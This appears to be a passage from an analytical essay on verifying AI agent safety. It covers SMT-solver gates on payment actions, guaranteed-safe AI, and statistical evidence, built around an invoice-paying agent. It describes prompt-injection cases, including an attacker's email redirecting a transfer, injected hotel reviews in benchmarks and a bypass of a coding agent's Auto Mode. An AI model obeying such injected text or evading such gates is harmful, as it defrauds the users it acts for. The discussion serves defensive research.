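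In one example, an agent tries to shut down a server. The record lists who owns the server, what depends on it and whether it is handling traffic. In the prototype, a high-risk action needs four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator, such as a policy check, a dependency check and a simulation. The credential then covers that one server for five minutes, and the broker checks again for traffic just before the shutdown.

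He and Yu argue that every important action in such a system has a record, an approval and a limited credential. They assume that the platform enforces the limits, that nobody can alter the records, that the approval rule works as configured, and that each record matches the action it describes. Given these assumptions, the result follows almost directly from the order of the steps. They acknowledge that the result doesn't show whether the policy or the decision was right.

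Like any combination of checks, the evaluators would all approve failure B unless one of them compared the account number with the supplier record.

### Who verifies the translation into logic

Wu and colleagues use a proof in the mathematical sense. In their system, the agent has to express each action in a fixed format, with an operation and its arguments. Ordinary code translates the action into a logical formula j, and an SMT solver checks whether

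s ∧ j ∧ Φ

can be true, where s describes the current state and Φ contains the safety rules. If it can, the action runs, and otherwise the system blocks it. In failure D, the state records 1,900 euros already spent, the new transfer would bring the total to 3,800, and a rule limits it to 2,000. All three can't be true, so the second payment doesn't go through.

They describe this as trapping the agent in a logical paradox, and suggest that the theorems of Gödel and Turing may provide a foundation. But the contradiction in such a case is just that 3,800 exceeds the limit of 2,000. The system works because the solver can decide such questions, so it does not rely on undecidability.

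The proof of the safety theorem proceeds step by step. The initial state satisfies the rules. At each step, the system either blocks the action, which leaves the state unchanged, or permits an action whose result satisfies the rules. So every state the agent reaches satisfies them. This reasoning is sound only if the formula describes what the action does. Wu and colleagues assume this under the name "Structured Intent Fidelity". Their statement of the assumption explains only why they need it, but in the proof it means that the real action matches the formula and has no other effects.

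Getting from Dana's sentence to a transfer involves several translations, and different people or programs are responsible for each.

| Translation | Who does it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request into a structured action | the model | nobody |
| The structured action into a formula | fixed code | people, by hand |
| The formula into what happens at the bank | the transfer tool | assumed correct |
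| The firm's intentions into safety rules | human experts | assumed complete |

Wu and colleagues keep the list of actions short so that people can audit how each one is translated into a formula. The system also builds the formula from the action that will run and ignores any proof the model offers, so the agent can't submit a harmless formula and then do something else. But the abstract says that agents must "losslessly formalize their intentions", and nothing in the system checks that they do. In failure B, the action is a transfer of 1,900 euros to the attacker's account, the formula describes it accurately, and the solver finds no conflict with Dana's limit.

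A solver that finds s ∧ j ∧ Φ possible has found one set of values for which the rules hold. If the formula doesn't fix every value, other values may break them. Suppose the agent pays an invoice of 2,100 dollars and the formula doesn't fix the exchange rate. At 0.90 euros to the dollar, the payment is 1,890 euros, so the solver accepts it. If the real rate is 0.97, the firm pays 2,037 euros, which is over the limit. A safer check tests whether s ∧ j ∧ ¬Φ is impossible, meaning that no allowed values break the rules. The two checks agree when the formula determines the new state completely, as it does in the paper's examples.

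In the main experiment, agents tried to exceed a transfer limit by splitting payments or changing the limit. The system judged every case correctly with five models, and a sixth produced no valid runs. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average. A language model used as a judge scored between 43.3% and 100%. Wu and colleagues describe these cases as illustrations. A simple gate that keeps a running total and blocks changes to the limit should also stop these attacks.

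*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for translating rules from ordinary language. The original text N and the formal policy P should agree about every action a in every state s that the system can reach:

N permits a in s ⇔ P permits a in s

This clearly defines a good translation, but nobody can prove that P meets the definition without a precise account of what N permits, which the translation was supposed to provide. A second model could produce another version for comparison, though both versions might share a mistake. The paper therefore also calls for a limit on how far P may differ from N when exact agreement cannot be achieved. Somebody who knows what the firm wants still has to read the rules or examine their consequences in particular cases. Proofs can reduce how much that person has to examine, for example by showing that two versions of a policy permit the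 same actions.

### The argument from missing specifications

The difficulty with translation suggests a general argument against proving that an agent has done its job:

1. A proof that an agent will succeed needs a specification of success.
2. An open-ended task has no complete specification when the agent starts.
3. So nobody can prove beforehand that the agent will succeed.

The first premise follows from what a proof is, so the argument depends on the second. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defends something close to that second premise by distinguishing closed-world from open-world tasks. In a closed-world task, such as a board game, the rules and the criteria for success are settled in advance. In an open-world task, the agent must help determine what counts as a valid action. It may need to find out what the user is asking for, which evidence it may use, which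 procedure it must follow and who can authorise the result.

Armesto and Kolb give the example of the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." A program can search for flights that arrive on time, but the request doesn't specify whether the traveller may pay more, which version of the company's travel policy applies or who must approve an international flight. An agent could find an excellent flight but rely on last year's policy. They suggest that in such cases, asking a question or finding the right document will often help more than letting the model reason for longer. They offer this as a hypothesis and report no experiments.

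Even Dana's short request is slightly open-ended. "October invoice" could mean the invoice Acme sent in October or the one for goods delivered in October. The agent could ask her, and her answer would make the task's specification more complete. So the second premise is true of many tasks at the start but need not stay true. A few questions may be enough to specify a payment, but probably not "negotiate a better deal with Acme", because Dana may recognise a good deal only when she sees it.

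Some terms are also hard to define. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that terms such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context and go beyond what formal policy languages can express. A policy can still contain a condition called `sensitive`, but somebody has to list the documents it covers. A proof can then show that no document on the list leaves the firm, but not that the list is complete.

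The argument's conclusion also applies only to proofs of success. A proof that the agent avoids a particular harm needs only a specification of that harm. Dana's firm can prove, without defining good bookkeeping, that its policy never permits more than 2,000 euros. Wu and colleagues correspondingly concede that their own system proves the absence of violations of the written rules "rather than the absence of unsafe behaviors".

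### The right recipient and a false summary

Supporters of formal methods can reply that safety depends on what an agent does, and that its actions are much easier to specify than its words. For example, code can check a message's recipient, sender and attachments without restricting its text.

An example shows how far this reply works. Suppose Acme writes that it will stop deliveries unless Dana's firm pays by 31 October. Dana asks her agent to summarise the correspondence and send the summary to her manager. The specification requires exactly one message, to the manager's registered address, with no attachments and nothing the manager isn't allowed to read. Suppose also that the firm proves its software enforces these requirements.

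The agent then sends a summary that wrongly gives the deadline as 30 November. The manager relies on it and postpones the payment, and Acme stops deliveries. Every property the firm proved is still true, but a text that someone relies on is also one of the agent's effects. The outcome is the same whether an attacker altered an email or the model made a mistake.

The firm could extend the specification to some of the content. If Acme's invoice has a field for the due date, code can copy the date into the summary without involving the model. Code can also check that each quotation appears in the original emails. But a summary made of accurate quotations can still mislead the manager, for instance by including Acme's usual payment terms and leaving out the threat. Whether an omission matters depends on what the manager needs to know, and the firm has no formal specification of that.

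Noninterference doesn't help, because it would require the same summary whatever the emails said. Labels help when another program reads the summary. If the summary is labelled untrusted, the manager's own agent can refuse to make a payment based on it. The manager can see the label too, but no software can control what a person concludes from a text.

Benchmarks have trouble scoring effects that are text, for the same reason. Garby and colleagues report that in CaMeL's original tests on travel tasks, one of the two successful injections was the agent quoting hotel reviews word for word. The reviews contained the attacker's text, so the automatic scoring counted the quotation as a success for the attacker. A user who asked to see the reviews might not mind the quotation, but it could do damage if another agent read it and followed the attacker's text.

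So the reply holds for harm that an agent does through its tools, such as sending money or disclosing a file to the wrong person, but not for harm that depends on what a reader believes. Harm through tools may be the main concern for an agent that mostly pays invoices. An agent that mostly writes reports could satisfy a complete specification of its tool calls and still do its job badly.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

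Some researchers hope to include such consequences in the proof. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a research programme called guaranteed-safe AI. In this programme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

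A gate in front of a bank account is a small example of the same design. Its world model describes what each tool does, its specification is the policy, and its verifier is the code that checks each call. The model can be accurate because it covers only a few operations. Even so, Zhu and Wang's protocol for checking payments as they take effect had to assume that its list of routes was complete.

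Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that nobody can build a sufficiently accurate model of the things people most want to protect. A mistake in the model can make a correct proof worthless. For the false summary, the model would have to predict what Dana's manager would conclude and do. For an AI system that helps with biology, it might have to predict how a new molecule would affect the human body.

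Supporters can answer that the world model need not describe everything in detail and can use cautious assumptions where knowledge is missing, as engineers design bridges for heavier loads than they expect. AI systems may also help people write the models and find the proofs, and a small trusted program can check a proof even if nobody trusts the system that found it. But that program can't check whether the world model is accurate. The proposal therefore looks most promising for systems with few kinds of action and well-understood effects, which describes payments fairly well but not free-text advice.

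### Statistical evidence

Where nobody can write a specification for a proof, people can still judge examples. Dana's firm could have someone compare a random sample of summaries with the original emails. If each summary is wrong with probability p, independently, the chance of finding no errors in n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives, for small p,

n ≈ 3 / p

Checking 300 summaries and finding no errors would support an error rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. To support a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, somebody would have to check about three million summaries and find no errors.

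Repeating a test adds less evidence than it seems to, because repeated runs tend to give the same result. In the LLMbda experiments, two of the models resisted the attacks that the agent's own plan could have carried out in all 141 runs, which covered 47 combinations of task and attack three times each. Garby and colleagues therefore count the runs as 47 cases, which establish only that the true resistance rate is probably between 92.4% and 100%.

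The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the sample. This may be reasonable for ordinary errors in summaries of supplier emails, at least until the firm changes its model or suppliers. It is not reasonable when someone is attacking the system, because attackers look for the cases that fail, as the researcher who bypassed Claude Code's Auto Mode did.

Armesto and Kolb propose letting an agent take an action on its own if the probability that the action meets all its conditions is at least a set threshold. The threshold is higher for more severe actions. To use invented numbers, a draft might need 80% and a payment 99.9%. This is sensible if the estimates are accurate. But if a model produces them after reading an attacker's email, the attacker may be able to raise the estimates as well as influence the model's other outputs.

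They also suggest a test that could help with translation. A tester rewords a request without changing its meaning, has the system produce rules for each version, and measures how much the set of permitted actions changes. If "up to 2,000 euros" and "no more than 2,000 euros" lead to different limits, at least one set of rules is wrong. Matching rules could still share an error.

Statistical evidence can support a proof as well as replace one. If a proof shows that the system is safe whenever assumption A holds, then

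P(unsafe) ≤ P(A is false)

A firm can gather evidence about the right-hand side, for instance by auditing a sample of its supplier record. If it phones 300 randomly chosen suppliers and every account number is correct, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the numbers are wrong. The proof shows that no email can direct a payment to an account outside that record.
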